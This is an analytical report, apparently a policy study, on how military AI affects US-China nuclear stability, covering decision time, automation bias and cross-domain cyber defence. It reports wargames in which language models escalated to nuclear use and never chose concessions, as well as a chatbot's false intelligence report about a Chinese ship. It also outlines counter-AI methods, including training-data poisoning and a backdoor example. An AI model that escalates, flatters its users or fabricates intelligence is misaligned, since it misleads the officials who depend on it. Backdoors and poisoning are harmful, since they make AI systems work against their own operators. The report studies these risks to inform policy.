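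The purpose of China's build-up partly determines whether it offsets these improvements. Rust (2026), in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, attributes the build-up largely to worry about American missile defence and conventional forces, and thinks China would have one less reason to avoid talks on reducing nuclear risks if it were more confident that its arsenal would survive an attack. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that such technical worries are the main cause. He points out that China did not expand its forces much after Ronald Reagan announced a space-based defence in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Manoeuvring missiles or better decoys would also counter missile defence better than silos do, and senior Chinese experts were calling the deterrent largely credible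 shortly before foreign researchers found the new silos. Zhao thinks Xi wanted a larger arsenal mainly to change how Washington treats China. According to Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, he has since added that Chinese leaders thought apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

Zhao makes a strong case that Golden Dome was not the original cause, since construction of the silo fields began in 2020, five years before Trump announced the program. The case against tracking as a cause is weaker. Zhao says silos are useful against a disarming strike, and a government that expected its trucks to become easier to find would have good reason to build silos. China was also much poorer in 1983 and 2002, so it may have shown restraint then because it lacked the money.

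If Rust is right, a joint finding that enough Chinese missiles would survive might slow the build-up. If Zhao is right, Beijing could accept the finding and keep building, and Americans who had expected a slowdown might take that as proof of bad faith. The delegates could guard against this by recording separate judgements on how many warheads would survive and why China is adding more.

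## Working out the effect on decision time and misjudgment

A country whose missiles would survive an attack can still start a nuclear war by mistake if its leaders wrongly think an attack has begun. AI could change the chance of this in four ways. It can lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. It can recommend more forceful action than a human adviser would. People may accept its output without checking it (*automation bias*). And it can direct conventional strikes that hit or seem to threaten nuclear systems, because nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, vehicles and satellites (*entanglement*).

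### Thirty minutes, with and without software

Suppose a government plans to launch on warning, and its satellites detect missiles launched from a country 30 minutes' flight away. Sending the order and firing take four minutes, so the order has to leave by minute 26. The leaders have from the minute the evidence is ready until that deadline to judge it. The timings in this table are invented.

| Step | People only | Software helps | Software helps, earlier deadline |
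|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Minutes 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Staff classify it | 2–6 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Everyone waits for radar | 6–14 | 3–14 | 3–14 |
| Staff compare radar and satellite data | 14–17 | 14–15 | 14–15 |
| Staff brief the leaders | 17–20 | 15–16 | 15–16 |
| Leaders decide | 20–26 | 16–26 | 16–18 |
| Order goes out and missiles fire | 26–30 | 26–30 | 18–22 |
| **Time for judgment** | **6 minutes** | **10 minutes** | **2 minutes** |

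Faster classification saves no time here, because everyone still has to wait for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon. Software saves time afterwards by comparing the two sets of data in one minute instead of three and having a summary ready for the briefing. Together, these give the leaders four more minutes.

In the last column, the leaders fear that the attacker's software has located their communication links and that missiles from nearby submarines will cut those links at minute 22. They have to send the order by minute 18. This fear moves their deadline eight minutes earlier, which outweighs the four minutes their own software still saves them.

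A government could also save time by acting on a satellite warning before radar confirms it, which would be very dangerous. Suppose satellites detect 500 harmless rocket launches a year and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. That produces one false alarm every 20 years. But if the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, only about one alarm in 50 would be real. If radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, about two in three confirmed alarms would be real. This calculation assumes that radar errors are independent of satellite errors. If one AI model interprets both sets of data, it could make the same mistake with both.

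In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Software could apply the same reasoning only if its designers had thought of it or its training data contained something similar.

China's traditional plan was to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so it did not require a decision within 30 minutes. Time pressure would become acute if China moved to launch on warning, as the Pentagon believes it is doing. Better American tracking could add to the pressure by making it riskier to wait, even if China's warning system worked perfectly.

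Conventional war can also move too fast for leaders to keep up. Yang reported in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warned an audience at Tsinghua University of an unprecedented acceleration in the pace of battle. At the pace of the first day of the Iran war, American forces would strike about 250 targets in the six hours that Beijing might need to find out what had happened at one base.

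### Experts and models in a Taiwan crisis

Concern about machines and escalation predates language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that when the American military first tried replacing war-game players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also more likely to go nuclear.

Their own experiment compared language models with 214 people from government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia, who played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese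 casualties.

Lamparth and colleagues then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same game, with 80 games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9.

All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. When the researchers added the president's priorities to its briefing, it fired more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. It may have given too much weight to the first priority, which was to protect American lives. Whatever the reason, a commander could not assume that such a model would follow an instruction to be careful.

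The simulated discussions were also poor, with what the researchers called a "farcical harmony" among the imaginary players. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A real staff is useful partly because some members object, and the models did not reproduce that disagreement.

### Newer models in longer games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen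 action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs careful reading because the counts are tiny. Gemini's 7 percent represents one game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14 percent represents two games, and in both the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

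Deadlines seem to have greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent when there was a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. But an armed force that tested such a model only in exercises without time limits could badly misjudge how the model would behave in a crisis.

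None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 percent of choices. In software that advises people, this lack of concessions may be more worrying than the nuclear strikes, because a president would probably notice a recommendation to use nuclear weapons but might not notice that a list of five options omitted a compromise. John F. Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis with such a compromise, secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

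Chinese models may have similar tendencies. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation, and *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tests whether they answer consistently in a US-China crisis over Taiwan.

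### What the games can tell a real staff

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his tournament remarkably high by historical standards. This compares games with real history, in which leaders knew that millions of people could die. A comparison with human players in the same games would be fairer, but his tournament had none. Lamparth and colleagues included human players, though their sample leaned towards an American perspective and the models they tested are now old.

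Payne says a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. He also says Lamparth and colleagues found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, but their results were mixed and don't support so strong a claim. Readers who learn about this research through summaries will probably think it is more settled than it is.

The larger gap is that Payne's models played the leaders, and those in *Human vs. Machine* simulated whole teams. In a real headquarters, an officer would read the model's advice and might argue with it or ignore it. To learn whether the advice makes staffs more aggressive, researchers would have to give the same crisis to many staffs, including Chinese ones, let half use the model, and compare their decisions.

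The existing games show that a particular model, given particular instructions, can have a strong tendency its users might not expect, and that a deadline or a line in the briefing may change that tendency. This evidence justifies testing a model before putting it in a headquarters, but it is not enough to predict how often a headquarters would follow the model's advice.

### When people stop checking

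A human check catches errors only if the person is willing to disagree with the system. Suppose a system raises a false alarm in one case in 100 and an officer catches 90 percent of the false alarms. One case in 1,000 then reaches the commander as an error. A better system raises half as many false alarms, but the officer has grown used to it being right and catches only 40 percent of them. Three cases in 1,000 now reach the commander as errors, three times as many as before, even though the system is more accurate.

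In a 2024 survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The respondents were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, a short training course might move an officer from being slightly wary of AI to trusting it too much.

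Experts may not adjust well to an AI system's accuracy either. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and found no significant effect on their choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but one would expect such important information to make a visible difference.

Defense One (2026) describes newer research on language models. In January, researchers at Wharton found that users spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper in February found that flattering chatbots gave users a false sense of confidence. Neither finding is specific to the armed forces.

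The strike on the girls' school in Minab is a poor example of automation bias, at least for now. Some media reports listed over-reliance on AI among its causes, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign who blame human error. The two explanations could overlap, since failing to check a machine's work is also a human error.

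### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of AI nearly causing a clash between the US and China comes from a CNN article of 18 September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began planning to act on the report.

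The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's report of the incident relied on four anonymous sources. According to CNN's account, relayed in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into an intelligence report. Service members were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

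Turning the chatbot's answer into a standard report may have done as much harm as the original error, because a guess in that format looks like something an analyst has checked. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single set of standards for verifying AI-generated information, and that several sources thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily.

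CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one anonymous source's opinion, although War on the Rocks repeats it without saying so. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute, but a war would have required several further decisions in Washington and Beijing. The report was about cargo, but the headline in The Indian Express calls it a "false nuclear warning", which could suggest a missile attack.

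Intelligence can be wrong without AI. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors found none aboard. But in 2026, if CNN's sources are right, one analyst and a chatbot could produce both the false claim and a polished report of it with little help from anyone else.

The episode also shows why decision time matters. A sceptical officer has time to ask where a claim came from when intercepting a ship, but would have between two and ten minutes in the missile warning above.

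Chinese analysts drew a similar lesson. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) reports that Shen Yi of Fudan University warned against putting speed before verification. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in an American blunder. But American officials similarly told CNN that pressure to produce intelligence faster could cause more mistakes.

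### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

China's DF-26, a truck-mounted missile that can reach Guam, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy the conventionally armed missiles, which threaten their bases and ships, but might not want to attack the nuclear-armed ones.

Suppose 60 such launchers are in range and 20 carry nuclear warheads. If the Americans cannot tell them apart and attack all 60, they attack all 20 nuclear launchers. Now suppose software labels each launcher correctly 90 percent of the time, and commanders strike only those it labels conventional. They would hit two nuclear launchers on average, with an 88 percent chance of hitting at least one. If the software's accuracy improves to 98 percent, that chance falls to 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that better recognition could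 make entanglement less dangerous.

Chinese leaders would not see the labels, though. If American weapons landed among units that hold part of China's nuclear deterrent, perhaps dozens of times in an hour, they would have to guess whether the nuclear losses were accidents. An American assurance might not help much, because software that can recognise nuclear launchers to avoid hitting them can also be used to target them. Beijing would be relying on Washington's promise about how it used the software.

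Chinese attacks on American systems could create the same danger. American early-warning satellites would detect both Chinese conventional missiles flying towards Guam and nuclear missiles flying towards the United States. Chinese planning software built to find weak points in an American force might rank one of those satellites among its top targets. An officer in Beijing could approve an attack on it, by missile, laser or cyber intrusion, to protect a conventional operation. Officials in Washington could interpret the loss of the satellite as the start of a nuclear attack.

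Software can make this worse by treating targets as interchangeable. If its designers program it to maximise damage to enemy missile forces, it could select a nuclear base unless they also add a rule against doing so. They could include a list of forbidden targets or require a senior officer to approve any strike on a target that might be nuclear. But launchers move, so the list would quickly go out of date, and neither country will tell the other where its nuclear launchers are.

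### Where AI could calm a crisis

The ten minutes in the middle column of the time budget are a real benefit. Software that continuously compares sensors can catch a disagreement that a tired officer might miss near the end of a night shift. Its designers could also have it search for innocent explanations, such as a scheduled satellite launch, and show them beside the alarm. Helping people doubt a warning is probably the safest use of the software.

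Software stays more alert than tired officers, but it can make the same mistake at every station at once. Six copies of one model might all misread the same signal, which officers at six radar sites would rarely do. The extra alertness is therefore most useful where someone outside the system can still check the software's readings.

Simulation could also help, because researchers can rerun a model as often as they like but cannot easily reassemble 214 experts each time they change one line of a scenario. Payne thinks AI simulation could be a powerful tool if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. In his games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. American and Chinese experts could test that finding with human players, and either result would be useful to people who draft warnings.

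Chinese scholars are asking about the benefits of military AI as well as the dangers. *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, discusses whether faster decisions and more visible military operations will strengthen stability or increase miscalculation. More visibility could help a government disprove a rumour that the other side is mobilising, but it could also expose its own launchers, on which its confidence depends.

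### Which causes the two sides accept

Both governments have accepted, at least in general terms, that AI could contribute to a dangerous misjudgment. Beijing said so in its 2021 position paper, and the 2024 principle of human control over nuclear use would make little sense if neither government saw a risk. Experts also widely agree that keeping a human at the final step is not enough.

The Pentagon's April doctrine and Qi Haotian seem to agree that AI makes war faster, but the doctrine treats this as a possible reason for full autonomy, while Qi sees it as a threat to diplomacy. In a joint account, the two countries could record that AI speeds up war without choosing between these responses.

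The role of AI in nuclear command is less settled, and the disagreement does not follow national lines. Geiss told his Tsinghua audience that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban unrealistic. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which automation made nuclear threats more credible because it left people less able to back down. That might give a government a reason to automate more for deterrence, but being less able to back down would be dangerous in a false alarm.

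Neither government appears to have taken a public position on whether language models tend towards escalation. The evidence comes mostly from American and British researchers using American models, so Chinese delegates could fairly ask for the tests to be repeated with Chinese models and players.

Entanglement is likely to be the most contentious of the four. American officials can say that China causes the problem by mixing nuclear and conventional missiles, while Chinese officials can answer that it arises only if the United States bombs the mainland. Both sides could still accept that Beijing may conclude its deterrent is under attack if a conventional strike hits a mixed missile force, and that Washington may conclude the same if it loses a warning satellite.

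## Why tools that defend AI systems across domains divide the two sides

Most of the effects described so far depend on AI systems that keep working during a war. Each military expects the other to attack its AI systems and is looking for ways to defend them. Some defences involve breaking into the other side's networks, jamming its radios or disabling its satellites, and the other side would struggle to tell these from the start of an attack. In his essay for Kim, Qi Haotian mentions "how to tailor defense tools for AI systems that span multiple military domains" only as an example of a question on which the two countries may find it hard to agree, then moves on to areas where cooperation looks easier. But the question is hard to postpone, because an AI system's effect on a crisis depends partly on how its owner protects it.

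### How one military would attack another's AI

A *counter-AI operation* aims to deceive, degrade or destroy an opponent's AI system. In May 2025, the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described such operations in a series on intelligentized warfare. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the newspaper divided the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that hitting all three at once is the most reliable method.

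An attack on data alters an AI system's inputs or its training data. Troops can coat a vehicle to match another type's radar and heat signatures, imitate a vehicle's engine vibration, or insert false records into the opponent's databases. Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a desert training ground, in which the "Red" force set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The "Blue" force's AI-assisted targeting chose the decoys, and Blue gave away its own positions by firing at them. The umpires ruled that Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. This is the winning commander's account of an exercise, so it is better evidence of what the PLA practises than of how well such deception would work on American software.

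An attack on the algorithm exploits the way a model turns data into answers. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists several methods, including the *backdoor*. For example, an attacker could slip a few hundred altered pictures into the training data for a model that recognises trucks, so that it learns to ignore any truck with a certain mark on its roof. The model would pass every ordinary test, because no truck in the tests has the mark, but in a war it would miss the attacker's trucks, which would all be marked.

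Computing power is the most physical of the targets. The Chinese article distinguishes "hard-kill" attacks, in which missiles or cyberattacks disable data centres and communication links, from "soft-kill" attacks, which flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. Sorting through the noise wastes the opponent's computing capacity, though the noise destroys nothing.

NDU Press (2025) counts about 370 articles on military theory in *PLA Daily* in 2023, of which 132 discussed the military use of AI. One article among so many shows what Chinese officers are debating, not what they have been ordered to do. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024) also warns that PLA doctrine is often well ahead of capability.

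Americans are also writing about attacking the other side's AI. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, called for a doctrine that would include polluting Chinese language models and using radio-frequency weapons against the computers that support AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that the United States could probably poison the data China uses to develop AI without breaking the international ban on the use of force, though they say they are not advocating it. Neither text is official, but together they would worry a Chinese officer in much the same way that *PLA Daily* would worry an American reader.

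### Defences that stay in place

A military can *harden* an AI system, making it more difficult to fool or break, without touching anything that belongs to the opponent. Engineers record where each training image came from, search finished models for backdoors and attack their own software to find its weak points. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA has a programme on models that resist deception, and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies has one on detecting backdoors. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Qi'anxin sell tools that filter a model's inputs and outputs.

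Spare capacity helps when hardening fails. If a headquarters has one link to its sensors, and that link has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack, the headquarters has a 50 percent chance of losing contact with them. With three such links that fail independently, that chance falls to 12.5 percent. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), argue that AI pushes armed forces towards decentralised networks of this kind, which are more flexible and harder to destroy. They think this change strengthens conventional deterrence between great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact.

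Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao are more pessimistic in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024). They expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace to its source. Both pairs of scholars may be right, since a network with many spare links could survive an attack, but a government cannot threaten an attacker it can't identify.

The last resort is a person who notices that the software is wrong and can carry on without it. Chinese military writers want commanders to train in simulations that include deception, so that instructors can see when an officer overrides bad advice and ask why. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that *PLA Daily* has also warned about models that distort facts to suit their users. Such models would weaken this last resort when it is most needed, because an officer has little reason to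 suspect that someone has poisoned his software if its output confirms what he already thinks.

These defences are usually the least alarming, but spare capacity can look like a weapon. Jiang observes that Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite network, makes the American space system more resilient by spreading the work over thousands of satellites. He also thinks it endangers Chinese satellites, because Starlink craft have repeatedly come close to China's space station and could in future carry interceptors or jammers.

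The other reason is that some of the AI systems being defended threaten the rival country. If the United States hardens its early-warning software, China benefits too, because a false alarm becomes less likely. If the United States hardens the software that tracks Chinese missile launchers, China is worse off, because it can no longer count on blinding that software in a crisis. Chinese decoys are a counter-AI operation against American tracking, but they are also among the gentler ways for China to protect its ability to retaliate.

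### Defences that reach the other side

A *cross-domain defence tool* protects an AI system in one domain by acting in another. For example, Chinese missiles might be aimed at an American command post on Guam that uses AI to direct air defences. The table lists what the post's defenders might do and how each action could look from Beijing.

| Tool | How it would protect the command post | What Beijing might see |
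|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Chinese networks | Reveals or stops an attack before it begins | Foreign code in its missile command |
| Jamming | Cuts the links that guide drones and missiles | Loss of radio contact with some of its forces |
| Action against satellites | Denies the attackers up-to-date coordinates | An attempt to blind it before a larger attack |
| Strikes on launchers | Destroys missiles before they fire | Bombing of a force that includes nuclear missiles |
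| Threat of retaliation | Persuades China not to attack | A threat that may extend to nuclear weapons |

An American force planning to attack China first would want to take most of these steps too. Chinese commanders would see that they had lost a radio link or a satellite but not the purpose behind it, and because of entanglement, the lost system might also serve their nuclear forces. The tools also work best before the opponent has fired, so a defender who uses them well will often appear to have started the war.

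Chinese planners are considering the same tools. A PLA Daily (2021) article on drone warfare describes drone attacks and defence against them as intertwined, and says defenders should draw on forces in every domain. It treats this as common sense, and the advice is militarily sound.

In the chapters on space in Kim, each author presents the other country's weapons as the problem. Frank Rose, a former American official, lists Chinese jammers, lasers, cyber weapons and anti-satellite missiles. Guo Xiaobing lists American weapons, and notes that the interceptors the United States built to stop missiles can also destroy satellites, as one did in 2008 when it hit a failing American spacecraft. He adds that China's anti-satellite missiles were not operational, citing an assessment by the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation. Both lists were reasonable when they were written. Rose also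 concedes that American interceptors in orbit would give China and Russia a strong reason to destroy them early in a conflict.

Threats of retaliation also divide the two sides. In the same volume, Bruce MacDonald, another former American official, writes that Chinese officers and analysts regard American missile-warning satellites as legitimate targets even in a conventional war. He says American warnings against this drew "little more than a shrug". The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to an attack on warning systems. Americans see this threat as protecting satellites that both countries should want to keep working. Guo reports that Chinese scholars think American threats to answer attacks in space with nuclear weapons lower the threshold for nuclear war.

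### The cybersecurity dilemma

Intrusion is the tool that causes the most trouble in peacetime, because it has to begin long before a war. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations explains the problem in Kim as a *cybersecurity dilemma*, the scholar Ben Buchanan's term for when a state's defensive actions in cyberspace look offensive to the state they are meant to guard against.

Suppose American officers want to protect a targeting system from Chinese hackers. If they watch only their own network, they will learn of an attack only once it has reached them. To learn of it earlier, they break into the network the hackers work from and leave a program there to keep watch. The Chinese find the program, which has collected information and, with a small update, could also delete files. They can't tell which use the Americans intended, so they assume the worse one and break into an American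 network to find out. The American officers discover that intrusion, which seems to confirm their original fear.

Lyu Jinghua, a retired PLA colonel who wrote the Chinese essay on cyberspace in the same volume, explains why nuclear and cyber specialists are especially likely to misread each other. In nuclear affairs, a state seeks security by signaling clearly that it will retaliate. Cyber specialists seek security by detecting threats early, which involves constantly entering an adversary's systems to learn its capabilities. They may consider a probe of a missile unit's network routine, while the officers responsible for the missiles may take it for an attempt to disable their deterrent.

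She also describes a mismatch in how the two countries rate each other. China believes it lags far behind in cyberspace, so it assumes the Americans can easily tell Chinese spying from a Chinese attack. Many American experts believe China has roughly caught up and that the open American economy is more exposed than China's. If she is right, Chinese operators may take too little care to show that they are only spying, because they expect the Americans to recognize it, while the Americans are not inclined to assume that an intrusion is harmless.

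American doctrine favors early intrusion. *Persistent engagement* is US Cyber Command's idea that it should be in constant contact with adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting for major attacks. Its *defend forward* policy extends this into foreign networks, to disrupt attacks at their source. According to Lyu, a 2018 presidential directive reportedly also made it easier to approve offensive operations that fall short of a use of force.

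Segal says that the doctrine blurs offence and defence, and that public descriptions of it are vague. Those descriptions cover sending teams to help allies search their own networks, sharing intelligence with companies, and placing malware in an adversary's electrical grid. The first two alone would worry few governments, but because all three share one name, a Chinese analyst has some grounds for suspecting the harmless activities too. Jiang reports that Chinese strategists fear the visits to allies, which Americans call "hunt forward" operations, could serve as a base for wider attacks on China.

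Defending forward has a sensible rationale, because attackers can try thousands of times and need to succeed only once, so a defender who acts only within its own networks will eventually lose. Promises have not been a convincing substitute. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal business secrets through cyberspace, but the agreement had no means of verification. Segal writes that China seems to have used the period after signing to reorganise its cyber forces and soon resumed attacks on companies. Lyu says that China firmly believes it has kept its word. An American commander who accepts Segal's account will not want to rely on another promise, while a Chinese commander who accepts Lyu's will see the breakdown as a pretext for a more aggressive American policy.

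Segal mentions a growing academic literature that doubts that cyber operations are especially likely to escalate. States have intruded into each other's networks for decades without going to war over it. That record is reassuring about ordinary peacetime spying, but less so about an intrusion that Chinese officers discover in a nuclear command network while American carriers are approaching Taiwan.

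### Stopping missiles before they fly

*Left-of-launch* operations try to stop a missile before it is launched (to the left of launch on a timeline), using cyberattacks and jamming to disable its electronics or cut it off from its commanders. Lyu says that Chinese concern draws on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and on the left-of-launch attacks that the United States is thought to have carried out against North Korea's missile programme.

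Americans usually discuss cyberattacks that stop missiles from launching as a cheaper form of missile defence. An interceptor has a few minutes to hit a fast object in flight, whereas malware might keep a dozen missiles on the ground. That description is fair if the missiles are conventional and about to be fired at the command post on Guam, but disabling China's nuclear missiles would have the same effect as a disarming first strike. An attack is also difficult to limit to one kind of missile when the two kinds share bases or communications.

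China can count orbital interceptors but not malware, and if an inspection finds no malware, China may never know whether the inspection missed something. In the American essay on AI in Kim, Lora Saalman writes that Chinese experts are particularly interested in how machine learning could help left-of-launch operations. Machine learning could improve jamming, generate fake orders that look authentic, or poison the data commanders use to judge whether an attack is under way. The same techniques can also help defenders, so a contract for such software would not reveal whether it was meant for attack or defense.

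A left-of-launch tool also loses value if its owner waits, because the Chinese may find the malware, replace the infected computers or fire the missiles. Segal calls this pressure "use it or lose it". In a crisis, American commanders with access to Chinese missile networks would have a reason to act before they lost it, and Chinese commanders who suspected such access would have a reason to launch while they still could.

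### Accusations in both directions

The United States accuses China of a series of intrusions with code names ending in "Typhoon". Volt Typhoon has the clearest military relevance. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had gained footholds in the networks of power, water and transport operators so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denies the accusation.

In October 2025, according to Jiang, China's Ministry of State Security made a counter-accusation, saying it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022. The centre keeps the country's standard time, which matters to AI because software that combines satellite and radar readings has to know exactly when each sensor recorded its data. A warhead coming in at seven kilometres a second moves 700 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small error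 in one clock could make a single object look like two. The centre's importance to AI doesn't show what the alleged intruders wanted, and they may simply have been spying.

If both accusations are true, each country has done roughly what it condemns in the other. An American could describe a foothold in a Chinese network as defending forward, and a Chinese officer could call one in an American power company deterrence, but neither description would reassure the people who found the intruder. The two governments have also lacked a good way to ask each other about such discoveries. Segal notes that their 2016 cyber hotline dealt with crime and appears to have been a dedicated email address.

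### China's white paper and its own tools

China published its official position in November 2025, in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that it was the first Chinese arms-control white paper with a full chapter on emerging fields, covering outer space, cyberspace and AI. It is therefore the natural place to look for Beijing's view of cross-domain defence.

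The paper is quite perceptive about American tools. It accuses "a certain country" of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and strategic offence, and it opposes Golden Dome by name. It also objects to deploying cyber forces in the Asia-Pacific in the name of "cybersecurity cooperation", arguing that this raises the risk of miscalculation and escalation. An American who accepts Segal's analysis would have to concede much of this.

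Beijing is far less demanding about its own forces. It says its missiles and missile defences are "exclusively" for self-defence, but does not accept the same assurance from Washington about American defences. It promises to take "all necessary measures" against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and wants a greater "cyber counterbalance ability". An American reader can't tell from either phrase whether Chinese operators would stay inside Chinese networks. "All necessary measures" could easily include everything that Cyber Command calls defending forward.

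The section on military AI calls for human control, legal compliance and prudence. It does not mention deceiving, poisoning or destroying other countries' AI systems, although six months earlier *PLA Daily* had described how to do all three. An arms-control paper would not normally list battlefield tactics, and American policy statements on responsible military AI don't list them either. Still, the omission leaves Americans without an official account of how the government's principles fit with the tactics described in the army's newspaper.

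There is a similar gap over timing. The white paper commits China to striking only after it is attacked. Segal writes that PLA analysts often stress seizing the information advantage at the very start of a conflict by attacking command computers, satellites and communication networks. Lyu answers that Chinese academics don't believe China would act pre-emptively or target critical civilian infrastructure. All three accounts could be right if Beijing counted an American cyber intrusion as the first attack, but then China's promise would do little to reassure the United States, whose doctrine calls for constant intrusion.

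### How the assumed defence changes the answer

Suppose a country uses AI to run a command system and is deciding in a crisis whether to attack first or wait. To use invented figures, a hardened system might keep working 90 percent of the time if the country attacks first and 80 percent if it waits, so attacking first gains 10 percentage points. If the country relies instead on forward defence, meaning tools that disable the opponent's forces or networks, the figures might be 90 and 40 percent, a gain of 50 points. The AI is the same in both cases, but waiting is riskier in the second because the opponent may discover the intrusions into its networks or fire the missiles those tools were meant to stop.

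We can use the gain to estimate roughly how likely the country must think an attack is before it attacks first. Let peace be worth 100, a war with a working command system 40, and a war without one 0. Moving first makes war certain and is worth 0.9 × 40, or 36. Waiting is worth 100 if the opponent doesn't attack. If the opponent does, it is worth 32 with hardening (0.8 × 40) and 16 with forward defence (0.4 × 40). If *p* is the chance that the opponent will attack, waiting is therefore worth 100 − 68*p* with hardening and 100 − 84*p* with forward defence. Moving first looks better once the value of waiting falls below 36.

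| Defence assumed | Works if owner moves first | Works if owner waits | Gain from moving first | Moving first looks better if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 94% |
| Hardening plus some forward defence | 97% | 82% | 15 points | 91% |
| Forward defence | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 76% |

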